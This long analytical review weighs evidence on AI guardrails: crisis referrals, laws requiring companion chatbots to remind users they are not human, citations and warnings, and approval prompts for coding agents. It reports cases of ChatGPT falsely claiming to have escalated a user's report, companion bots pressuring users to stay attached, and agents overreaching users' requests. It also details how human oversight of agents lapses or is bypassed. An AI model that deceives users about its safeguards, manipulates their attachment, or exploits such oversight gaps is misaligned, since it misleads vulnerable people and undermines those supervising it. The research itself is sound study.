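Every guardrail for people in crisis depends on them saying that something is wrong. A psychologist in Tang and colleagues' study said that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, clients can feel that she has broken their trust. Some decide to tell her nothing more because they don't want her to call the police again. She can often repair the relationship over the following sessions, but she doubted that a chatbot could.

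Her account is about human therapy, and she didn't say how many clients react this way. Other evidence suggests that the fear itself is common. Among the reluctant users in the Koko trial, 42.5 per cent chose "Don't want police called" as a reason for not using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues also cite a study in which about 40 per cent of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who avoided 988, the US crisis line, because it had once checked her location and she feared a police visit.

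Crisis lines sometimes send police to callers they believe are in immediate danger. According to Koko's message to worried users, this happens in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Fear of the police being sent may therefore keep away many more people than the practice affects. A chatbot could give users this information when it mentions a crisis line.

Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some Koko users denied being in crisis when they were. When the app told people that their posts suggested a crisis, 281 of the 1,580 replied that it had made a mistake. Given the detector's known error rate of about 9.5 per cent, the researchers would have expected only about 150 mistakes. Of those who denied a crisis and answered the later questions, 40.7 per cent said they had used a crisis service, about the same proportion as everyone else.

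There are other possible explanations. The detector may have been less accurate than its tests suggested, and some people may have wrongly claimed to have used a service. Even if people did hide a crisis, the trial can't show that the app's question caused them to, because everyone with a flagged post was asked.

Evidence about AI companies' own monitoring is weaker still. OpenAI's software flagged messages in the Raine case, and a company that finds such messages could ask its staff to read them or alert the police. Researchers would have to compare what similar people disclose with and without this monitoring to learn whether it makes users more guarded, which none of these studies did. Fear of the police among Koko users suggests that some people would say less, though others might say more because they want someone to notice.

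Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and that a referral leads 40 of them to help they would otherwise have missed. Suppose it also leads 100 people to hide such thoughts in future, and that each of them loses a quarter as much as each of the 40 gains. The harm then cancels 25 divided by 40, or about 63 per cent, of the benefit, so the referral still does more good than harm. It would do more harm than good if more than 160 people hid their thoughts. But if only six in 1,000 got help because of the referral, close to the rate of calls per display in the search advertisements, the harm would outweigh the benefit once 25 people hid their thoughts.

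A company can't avoid the problem by keeping quiet about its monitoring. One of the clinicians tells every new patient that the law requires her to act if she believes they are going to kill themselves. Patients can then keep such thoughts to themselves, and those who share them have accepted that she may have to act. Chatbot users who discover the monitoring only when the police arrive had no such choice, and they may warn other people not to confide in the chatbot at all.

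## Do reminders that a chatbot is not human reduce attachment?

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character and remembers the user from one conversation to the next. Some users become so attached that they neglect their friends, sleep or schoolwork. New York and California now require companies to remind some or all companion users that they are not talking to a human. Lawmakers assumed that the reminders would weaken the attachment, but two researchers argue that the reminders could strengthen it.

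### What the laws require

New York passed its law in May 2025 as part of *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025). The rule on reminders, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), took effect that November. California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, in October 2025.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets regular reminders | All users of companion chatbots | Users the company knows are minors |
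| When | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours while it continues | At least every three hours while an interaction continues |
| What the reminder says | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is not human, and the user should take a break |
| What other users get | – | A notice that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would be misled |
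| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if these are greater |

An earlier version of SB 243, described in a California Assembly committee paper, would have required reminders for every user at the start of an interaction and every three hours. Companies would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to spend more time in the app. Neither provision is in the final law.

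With a three-hour interval, many heavy users will rarely see a repeat reminder. A Californian teenager who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every evening will learn that it is an AI, but the law never requires the app to suggest a break. Neither law specifies how long a pause must be to restart the three hours. Preferences can also shift with much less use. In a four-week ChatGPT trial discussed in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), people moved towards preferring AI for emotional support after talking to it for only five minutes a day.

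New York State Assembly member Alex Bores explained the thinking behind the reminders in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as if it were human and had emotions, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" before they become attached.

A reminder could therefore inform users who think they are talking to a person, or refocus users who know they are not but have stopped thinking about it. Bores was describing the second group. The distinction matters because the main objection to reminders is that users already know they are talking to a chatbot.

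### The case against reminders

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, made that objection in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They used earlier research to predict what reminders will do. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument.

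The argument begins with the claim that people who form strong attachments to chatbots know that they are talking to an AI. Good evidence supports this part of the argument. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that she and Campos-Castillo had studied Replika users. The app openly advertises its companions as AI, but users formed long friendships and romances with them anyway. In an experiment with a different kind of chatbot, described below, at least 98 per cent of participants knew they had been talking to an AI, even when nobody had told them.

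Laestadius and Campos-Castillo then argue that people confide in a chatbot partly because it is not human. They expect it not to judge them, tease them or turn their classmates against them. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of research on humanlike technology, offers some support, noting that people sometimes disclose less to a counselling chatbot when it has human characteristics. But this is evidence about the chatbot's design, which affects more than whether users remember that it is a machine.

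The argument's next step is that confiding in someone makes people feel closer to them. Campos-Castillo cites decades of research on this in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026). *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot experiment by Lee and colleagues. When the chatbot disclosed things about itself, users revealed more and felt that the conversation was more intimate. But the researchers varied the chatbot's disclosures rather than the users', so the intimacy may have come from what the chatbot told users.

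Even if all this is right, it does not show that a reminder makes people confide more. A user who already knows that the chatbot is not human learns nothing from the reminder and has no obvious reason to say more after reading it. The reminder could still affect them by bringing the fact to mind at a particular moment, but it might equally make them hold back, as Bores hopes. The first step of the argument suggests that reminders will have little effect of any kind, which makes the later steps harder to believe.

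Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could cause distress. Researchers have described a "bittersweet paradox" in which users feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it is not a person. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI because it seemed they had "no one else". These users felt sad without any reminder, so it is an inference that a reminder would make them feel worse. The inference is plausible if the reminder appears while somebody is describing how lonely they are. The sadness might also prompt some people to look for human company.

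The most serious warning is that a reminder could add to suicidal thoughts in a few people by suggesting that they have to leave this reality to be with the chatbot. Campos-Castillo notes that a young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join a chatbot in its reality, and that two teenagers who died had both written in their notebooks a phrase from an online community about moving to other realities. She accepts that nobody knows whether that interest led to the chatbot use or whether other troubles led to both. She cites no case in which a reminder preceded a suicide attempt, so the deaths are a reason to study the risk but do not show that reminders create it.

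In the interview, Campos-Castillo also says that New York's reminder must state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". The law as enacted requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. Someone who feels loved by a companion might find the wording about emotion much more hurtful.

Reminding users that a chatbot is not human would backfire if it deepened their attachment. If the reminders only made lonely people sadder, that would be a side effect. There is better evidence for the side effect, but both are predictions.

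### Users who think it is a person

Other researchers recommend reminders. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a University of British Columbia news release, suggests that telling users within the chat that the bot is not human could help them avoid addiction. Karen Shen, a doctoral student there, says that "some users don't know that AI chatbots are not real because they're so convincing". According to Kokal, an expert panel of the American Psychological Association also encourages developers to include such reminders.

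The study behind the news release, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), did not test reminders. It analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots, and sorted the users into those absorbed in role-play, those attached to a companion and those who could not stop asking questions. One attached user wrote that the hardest part was knowing it wasn't real but being too used to it to stop. Three others were drawn to chatbots because an AI can't be hurt. These accounts fit Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument better than Shen's recommendation. But people who believe their companion is a person are unlikely to post about being addicted to a chatbot, so the study would probably have missed them.

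People who mistake a chatbot for a human may be rare, but they still need protection. They could include young children and some people with a cognitive impairment or severe mental illness. California's rule for adults may not help, because it depends on whether a "reasonable person" would be misled. A company could argue that a reasonable person would have understood, even if a confused user did not.

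Whether a reminder does more good than harm can depend on who sees it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 15 of 1,000 users think their companion is human, that a reminder corrects all of them, and that each gains ten times as much as a lonely user loses when the reminder saddens them. Showing it to everyone would then do more harm than good if it saddened more than 150 of the other 985. A company could avoid most of that harm by showing the reminder only when a user seems confused, for example when they ask to meet.

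The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Laestadius thinks the law should forbid chatbots from lying about what they are and companies from marketing them ambiguously. She objects to repeated notices for people who already know they are talking to a chatbot and never asked.

### What the experiments show

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned companion users to see reminders or break prompts. Laestadius told Kokal that such research is difficult because emotional crises are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and studies involving people in crisis are hard to get past an ethics board. The companies have the necessary data, but they would have to share it and agree to publish whatever the researchers found.

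The closest experiment concerns political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk briefly to a chatbot that argued for a policy. A third saw no label. Another third saw a card before the conversation stating that the content was AI-generated, and a banner throughout. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including those to persuade participants and hide that aim.

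The plain label had almost no effect. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 points with it. People also felt about equally warm towards the chatbot in both cases, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 5 points out of 100. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it (98 per cent), but 98 to 99 per cent of every group, including the one with no label, knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly a third of the people who saw no label thought they remembered one.

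Revealing the chatbot's instructions had a much larger effect. It cut the rise in support to 6.3 points and made people rate the chatbot about 5 points colder than those who saw only the label did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that a disclosure works when people learn something new from it.

These results cannot settle how reminders affect attachment, because a few minutes of conversation about policy is very different from a year-long relationship. They do suggest what a better notice might contain. A companion app could disclose that the company has instructed the character to keep users talking, if that is true. It could also warn that conversations are not confidential. Kwesi and colleagues report that many users wrongly think laws such as the US medical privacy act protect what they tell a chatbot. Either notice would give users a practical reason to hold back, though people in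 distress might then hide things they need to discuss.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) offers limited support for Bores's view. The researchers assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social lives, but those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more. If seeing it that way caused the effect, a reminder that changed how people saw the chatbot might help. However, these people also tended to have a stronger wish for connection, which a reminder would not weaken.

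Reminders also have to counteract the companion's other messages, some of which encourage attachment. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users say their companions told them they were needed. One companion constantly asked a woman to reassure him of her love. Another told a user that her parents might not understand how much a concert meant to her. Shen and colleagues report that Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". A notice every three hours seems unlikely to outweigh messages like these. Companies could instead remove such messages, which would address one source of the attachment without telling lonely people anything hurtful. The engagement rule in the earlier version of SB 243 might have covered some of them.

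### Do breaks help?

California's reminder also tells minors to take a break. Some evidence now suggests that a long break from AI is good for people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They paid the participants and used software to block more than thirty assistants.

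Loneliness fell more in the group that stopped for two weeks, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. This group also met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was slightly larger two weeks after the break ended, although only 442 people answered that survey. The break had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

We can learn little about break prompts from these results. The participants could not use AI during the break, whereas a teenager can dismiss a prompt and carry on. Even if a fortnight without AI reduces loneliness, a pause of a few minutes may not. Most participants were also not attached to a companion. Some 84 per cent used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Some apparently became less lonely because they asked friends or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have got from ChatGPT. Someone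 who uses a companion because they have no friends may not have that option.

Attached users who try to stop often fail. In Shen and colleagues' Reddit data, 13 people found it helpful to cut down or quit, while 15 did not. One kept deleting the app and downloading it again. Replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to work better, although what helped depended on why people used it. Hobbies, writing and similar activities helped in 18 of 19 cases among people absorbed in role-play. Spending time with other people helped all four attached users who mentioned it, but none of the three role-players who did. The numbers are small and come from people who chose to post, but they suggest that a prompt should propose something else to do, and that the best suggestion will vary from user to user.

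People may also resent a prompt that others think is good for them. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of AI for people with cognitive impairments, caregivers valued features that interrupted long conversations and directed users towards other people. They feared AI would weaken already fragile relationships. Users did not always welcome the interruptions, particularly when the AI was easier to reach than a person.

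### When a companion suddenly changes

A reminder briefly interrupts a user's relationship with a chatbot, but some guardrails change the relationship in a more lasting way. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, blocked erotic role-play with its companions. Users who had treated a companion as a partner found that it now rejected their sexual advances. The following month, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

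People can react to such changes as they would to losing a person. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines posts by users whose companions had changed or disappeared. Those who wrote about the companion as "he" or "she" often described grief and heartbreak, while those who treated it more like software complained about the quality of the service. Some users thought the companion had ended the relationship, and a few kept trying to repair it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that an ordinary software update can also make a teenager's companion unrecognisable, so companies can cause this distress without intending any guardrail.

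Laestadius told Kokal that erratic behaviour by the chatbot was among the things Replika users found most distressing, and that some said it made them feel suicidal. She uses this as an argument against reminders. But a partner who suddenly behaves like someone else is a much greater shock than a notice on the screen, so her evidence is a stronger argument against abrupt changes to a companion's character.

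Posts by grieving users cannot show how many people a change hurt or for how long, and they don't show that the change was wrong. If a company leaves a harmful feature in place because users are attached to it, more people will become attached, and removing it later will hurt more of them. The company can reduce the distress by applying the change to new users first and giving existing users notice. Luka's partial reversal had a similar result, since people who joined later never had the feature to lose.

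That solution does not protect children who are already using the app. A company that can't tell which users are children has to remove sexual content for everyone, including adults. A reliable age check could let it keep that content for adults, but they would have to prove their age to an app that holds their most private conversations.

Some users will also look for the old behaviour elsewhere. One person in Shen and colleagues' study was frustrated by Character.AI's filters and searched for a chatbot without any. They found one for sexual role-play and say their use of it became an addiction. Displacement like this could make a guardrail backfire, because the user ended up with a habit they considered worse. However, this is a single account, and the same person might have developed the habit on Character.AI if it had allowed sexual content.

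### The "Guard Rails Paradox"

A broader objection is that limits on closeness and continuity also remove something valuable. Jamhour calls this the "Guard Rails Paradox" in *Guard Rails and Distributed Relational Cognition*, a self-published philosophy paper. The paradox concerns people who work with an AI on long intellectual or creative projects, rather than people looking for a companion.

Jamhour argues that when a person and an AI work as partners, the most interesting abilities may belong to the two together. The person provides memory and judgement, and the AI provides quick inference and structure. To develop the partnership, they have to keep working together across many sessions, adapt to each other's style, explore questions that neither can answer and discuss how the collaboration is going. Safety rules hinder this when they restrict the AI's memory, enforce a neutral tone or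 make it answer questions about itself with a standard disclaimer. A rule meant to prevent unhealthy attachment could therefore also prevent good work. Jamhour accepts that the risks are real and proposes different levels of interaction for different uses, with users giving informed consent to the closer ones.

The evidence for this is thin. Jamhour relies on one extended collaboration of their own and on users' complaints that models have become less capable or refuse too much. Someone who values a collaboration is poorly placed to judge how much better it would have been with fewer rules, and models can get worse at a task for reasons unrelated to safety. Jamhour describes the paradox as "so far, a conceptual claim". Researchers could test it by giving similar teams the same model with and without a particular restriction, then having outsiders judge the work without knowing which version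 each team used.

Even if the claim is true, it describes a lost benefit. A researcher whose AI forgets last month's discussion loses something useful, but nobody becomes more dependent or is manipulated as a result. The loss is a side effect, like the loss from over-refusal, and could be worth accepting if the restriction protects enough people.

The conflict may also be smaller than Jamhour suggests. Kwesi and colleagues' 2025 audit of 87 chatbot apps found that some already let users turn memory between sessions on or off. Most of what Jamhour wants to preserve does not require affection. A model can remember a project, adapt to a colleague's way of working and admit uncertainty without telling the user it loves them or needs them to come back.

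## Do warnings and approval prompts make people more careful?

Warnings, labels, citations and approval prompts leave the decision with the user. A refusal can stop someone who isn't paying attention, but a warning helps only people who notice it and can then tell a good answer from a bad one.

### When a sign of safety replaces checking

Citations can help users catch a chatbot's mistakes, but they can also make an answer seem reliable to people who never check them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For 87 of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the real ones with links chosen at random from other participants' questions.

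People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations did not increase trust more than one did. People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about one in ten. Checking meant holding the mouse over a number to see a web address, so people probably read a source for even fewer answers.

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their results are less clear. Random citations earned less trust than valid ones. The only direct comparison between random citations and none covers answers whose citations people had checked. Trust in these answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Glancing at a citation's address may have been enough to remove the extra trust, but people who looked may also have been more sceptical to begin with. The researchers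 didn't assess whether the answers were true, so the experiment can't show that citations led anyone to believe a false one.

Labelling some items can also change how people see the rest. If a social media site marks AI-generated images, users may assume that an unmarked image is genuine and then believe the claim beside it. Misinformation researchers call this the implied truth effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper about crediting AI-made content, describes a study in which AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones.

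Labelling some false posts can make people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones, and this matters more when fewer false posts get a label. As an invented example, suppose that one false post in five has an AI-generated image and is labelled, and that the label cuts belief in those posts by 20 percentage points but raises belief in the other false posts by 5 points. Averaged over all false posts, the fall is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points and the rise is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so they cancel out. If three in five were labelled, belief would fall by a net 10 points. Researchers will miss the effect if they test only posts that qualify for a label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, makes this criticism of an earlier experiment in which every image was both AI-generated and misleading.

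A chatbot can also give false assurance by claiming to have a safeguard that doesn't exist. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, by the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler (2025), analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, the chatbot encouraged Brooks to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands.

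When Brooks realised what had happened, he wanted to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review and, a few hours later, that it had submitted several critical flags. Both statements were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review and cannot see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

Brooks was sceptical and contacted OpenAI's support staff himself, which someone who believed the chatbot would have had no reason to do. Their first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Adler mentions another distressed user who thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, and who later died in an encounter with police. This kind of false assurance should be easier to fix than the others. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly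 testing whether it describes them honestly.

### Doubting right and wrong answers alike

A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes gives users a reason to doubt its answers but doesn't help them decide which ones to doubt.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and users accept 90 per cent of its answers whether they are right or wrong. If a warning lowers acceptance to 70 per cent for right and wrong answers alike, users accept 4 fewer wrong answers and 16 fewer right ones. The warning is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the chatbot answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, the same warning leads users to accept one fewer wrong answer and 19 fewer right ones. A blanket warning therefore becomes harder to justify as models become more accurate, unless the remaining mistakes are very harmful.

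The closest experiments test labels on published content rather than warnings inside a chatbot. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on a representative sample of British adults. All of them saw the same article, but only half saw a label saying that AI had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy.

Labels can also make people doubt true information. In the study described in *Unspectacular Feed*, people became more sceptical of true claims when the accompanying image had an AI label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* cites a similar result for news headlines. Participants trusted labelled headlines less even when they were true, because they took the label to mean AI had written the whole text.

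Other researchers have found no effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about policy proposals that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the messages changed people's views, how accurate people found them or whether people intended to share them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's plain label had just as little effect on persuasion by a chatbot.

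One possible explanation is that readers can judge an argument for themselves, whoever wrote it, but have to trust that somebody checked the facts in a news report. Chatbot users already know that an AI wrote the answer, so they probably learn even less from a permanent disclaimer.

More specific warnings may work better. *Unspectacular Feed* distinguishes labels about how content was made from labels warning that it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the second kind was better suited to discouraging people from sharing them. However, someone first has to identify the misleading posts, and a chatbot would have to identify its own doubtful answers.

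### Making people think before they decide

Designers can instead make users do some of the thinking, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. For example, a medical chatbot could ask a doctor for a diagnosis before showing its own. In theory, this avoids indiscriminate doubt because the doctor will look hardest at the cases where the two diagnoses differ. But it takes time, and it does little for people who ask because they have no idea of the answer. If a chatbot requires a guess before every reply, some users will type anything to get past the screen.

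Thinking about permissions in advance doesn't always help, either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, appointments and an airport trip. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget. Some participants approved actions one at a time, some had a model review them, and others set rules beforehand about spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

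*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests, found that the rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than either alternative. One likely reason is that the rules were too coarse. Spending, sending and deleting each included both necessary and unwanted actions, so a rule that blocked the unwanted ones would have blocked necessary ones too. Participants mostly chose to have the agent ask for approval each time, and they explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions.

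### How closely do people read approval prompts?

An approval prompt requires a response, but users can click a button without thinking. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. By contrast, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

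A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading. If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 per cent of all requests. Users may also reject more plans simply because a plan contains more to disagree with. To test whether users are paying attention, someone has to plant a request they should reject.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt, though nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

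The fall is consistent with habituation, but that explains only a small part of the failure, since about 83 per cent of testers missed the command even early on. Some may already have formed the habit in other work. Others may not have cared because the code wasn't theirs, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic was also using the results to justify an automatic alternative, so it had an interest in the testers doing badly.

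Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. But 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If these self-reports are accurate, many people save their attention for the requests that matter most.

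However, people may not notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise agents, began with 12 everyday AI users and found that they were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. Surveys will miss such lapses.

Many users turn approval prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

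Even a careful user can't always tell what approving a prompt would allow. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31.

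*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most common prompts show only a command on one line. Fuller previews usually accompany file changes or whole plans, which may be another reason users reject plans more often.

### Drivers who learned the timing

People can also learn to satisfy a check without doing what its designers wanted. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who had never used partial automation and who each drove a Tesla for a month. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. If the car detected no turning force on the steering wheel, it displayed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, and eventually it slowed down and disabled Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

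Drivers triggered 26 per cent more initial reminders per 1,000 miles by the fourth week than in the first, but 64 per cent fewer warnings that escalated. In the seconds around the initial reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers put their hands back as quickly as before, but took them off again about a second sooner once the reminder stopped. In 126 cases, they nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

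The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car escalated its warnings. This differs from habituation, because they still responded to the reminders. An evaluator who counted only the escalated warnings would have concluded that drivers were paying more attention.

The sensor was also a poor measure of attention. About half of the initial reminders appeared when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that if you train people to think attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "that's exactly what they'll do".

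The study was small and did not measure crashes. It also had no comparison group without reminders, and without them the Tesla drivers might have looked away for even longer. They may have relaxed because they had got used to Autopilot or, as in risk compensation, because they felt safer with it on. IIHS also describes a study of 29 people who drove Volvos with a similar system. In two of the three groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted while using it in the second half of the month than in the first.

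### Trust or inattention?

Users who check an agent less over time may have learned that it is reliable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people in their first 50 sessions with Claude Code let it run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

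Some evidence suggests that the trust was justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of careful supervision, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop a bad action by rejecting it and have to interrupt instead. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32 per cent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Neither reason shows that a user would notice a dangerous command, and an interruption may come too late if the agent has already deleted something. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

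Developers in one survey did not seem to relax their review only where it was safe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that those who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were not significantly more likely to use other safeguards. For most kinds of action, developers working on systems where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving without close review more often than others did.

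Many developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully still approved some of its actions without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often did this for at least one kind of action, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because an action can do damage that never shows up in the code, such as exposing a password.

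Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approvals either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because people who hand more kinds of work to agents may both see more incidents and approve more actions. But the finding gives little support to the idea that information about risks is enough to make people careful.

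An evaluator can distinguish trust from inattention by comparing how often people reject harmless and dangerous requests. Users who are trusting but attentive will approve nearly all harmless requests and still reject dangerous ones, while inattentive users will reject both at about the same low rate. In the Anthropic experiment, testers rejected about 5 per cent of dangerous commands late in a session, not far above the 3 per cent of ordinary prompts that Claude Code users reject in real use. The comparison is rough because the two groups were doing different work, but it suggests that by then a command's danger had little effect on whether testers approved it.

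Evaluators can also watch how users respond when circumstances change. Users whose trust rests on experience should check more closely after the agent makes a mistake or when they start using an unfamiliar agent, while users who approve actions out of habit will carry on as before. *Looks Fine to Me* compared how 36 programmers supervised an agent when its work was correct, silently flawed or visibly failing. Silent flaws are the best test of whether users are checking carefully, because almost anyone will look again at a program that crashes.

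Planting requests also has drawbacks. Frequent false alarms would annoy users, and if the planted requests all looked alike, people could learn to spot only those, much as the Tesla drivers learned the timing of the reminders. The designer also has to make sure that approving a planted request has no effect.

### Asking less often

If users' attention is limited, asking for approval less often may be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent that asks five times can be safer than one that asks hundreds of times, because the user will read each of the five requests.

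Anthropic's test results allow a rough estimate of whether fewer prompts would help. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a session, including three dangerous ones that are equally likely to come at any point. If it asks for approval every time, and the user catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent after that, the average catch rate is 7 per cent. The user then stops an average of 0.21 dangerous actions per session. If the agent asks about only five actions, two of them dangerous, the user stops 0.34. If only one of the five is dangerous, the user stops 0.17, fewer than when the agent asks about everything. Asking less often helps only if the software flags enough of the dangerous actions, and in all three cases most of them get through.

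A sandbox relies less on the user's attention. It confines the agent to certain folders and approved internet addresses, where it can work without asking. If the agent tries to reach anything else, the user gets a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxing reduced prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use. The sandbox needs both limits because an agent with unrestricted internet access could send out private files, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the internet.

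The 84 per cent figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. But a sandbox protects them even if they don't, because it limits the damage the agent can do without permission. The sandbox is less useful when the work requires wide access to the internet or the rest of the computer. Users also have to adjust the settings for each new tool, which gives them a reason to turn the sandbox off.

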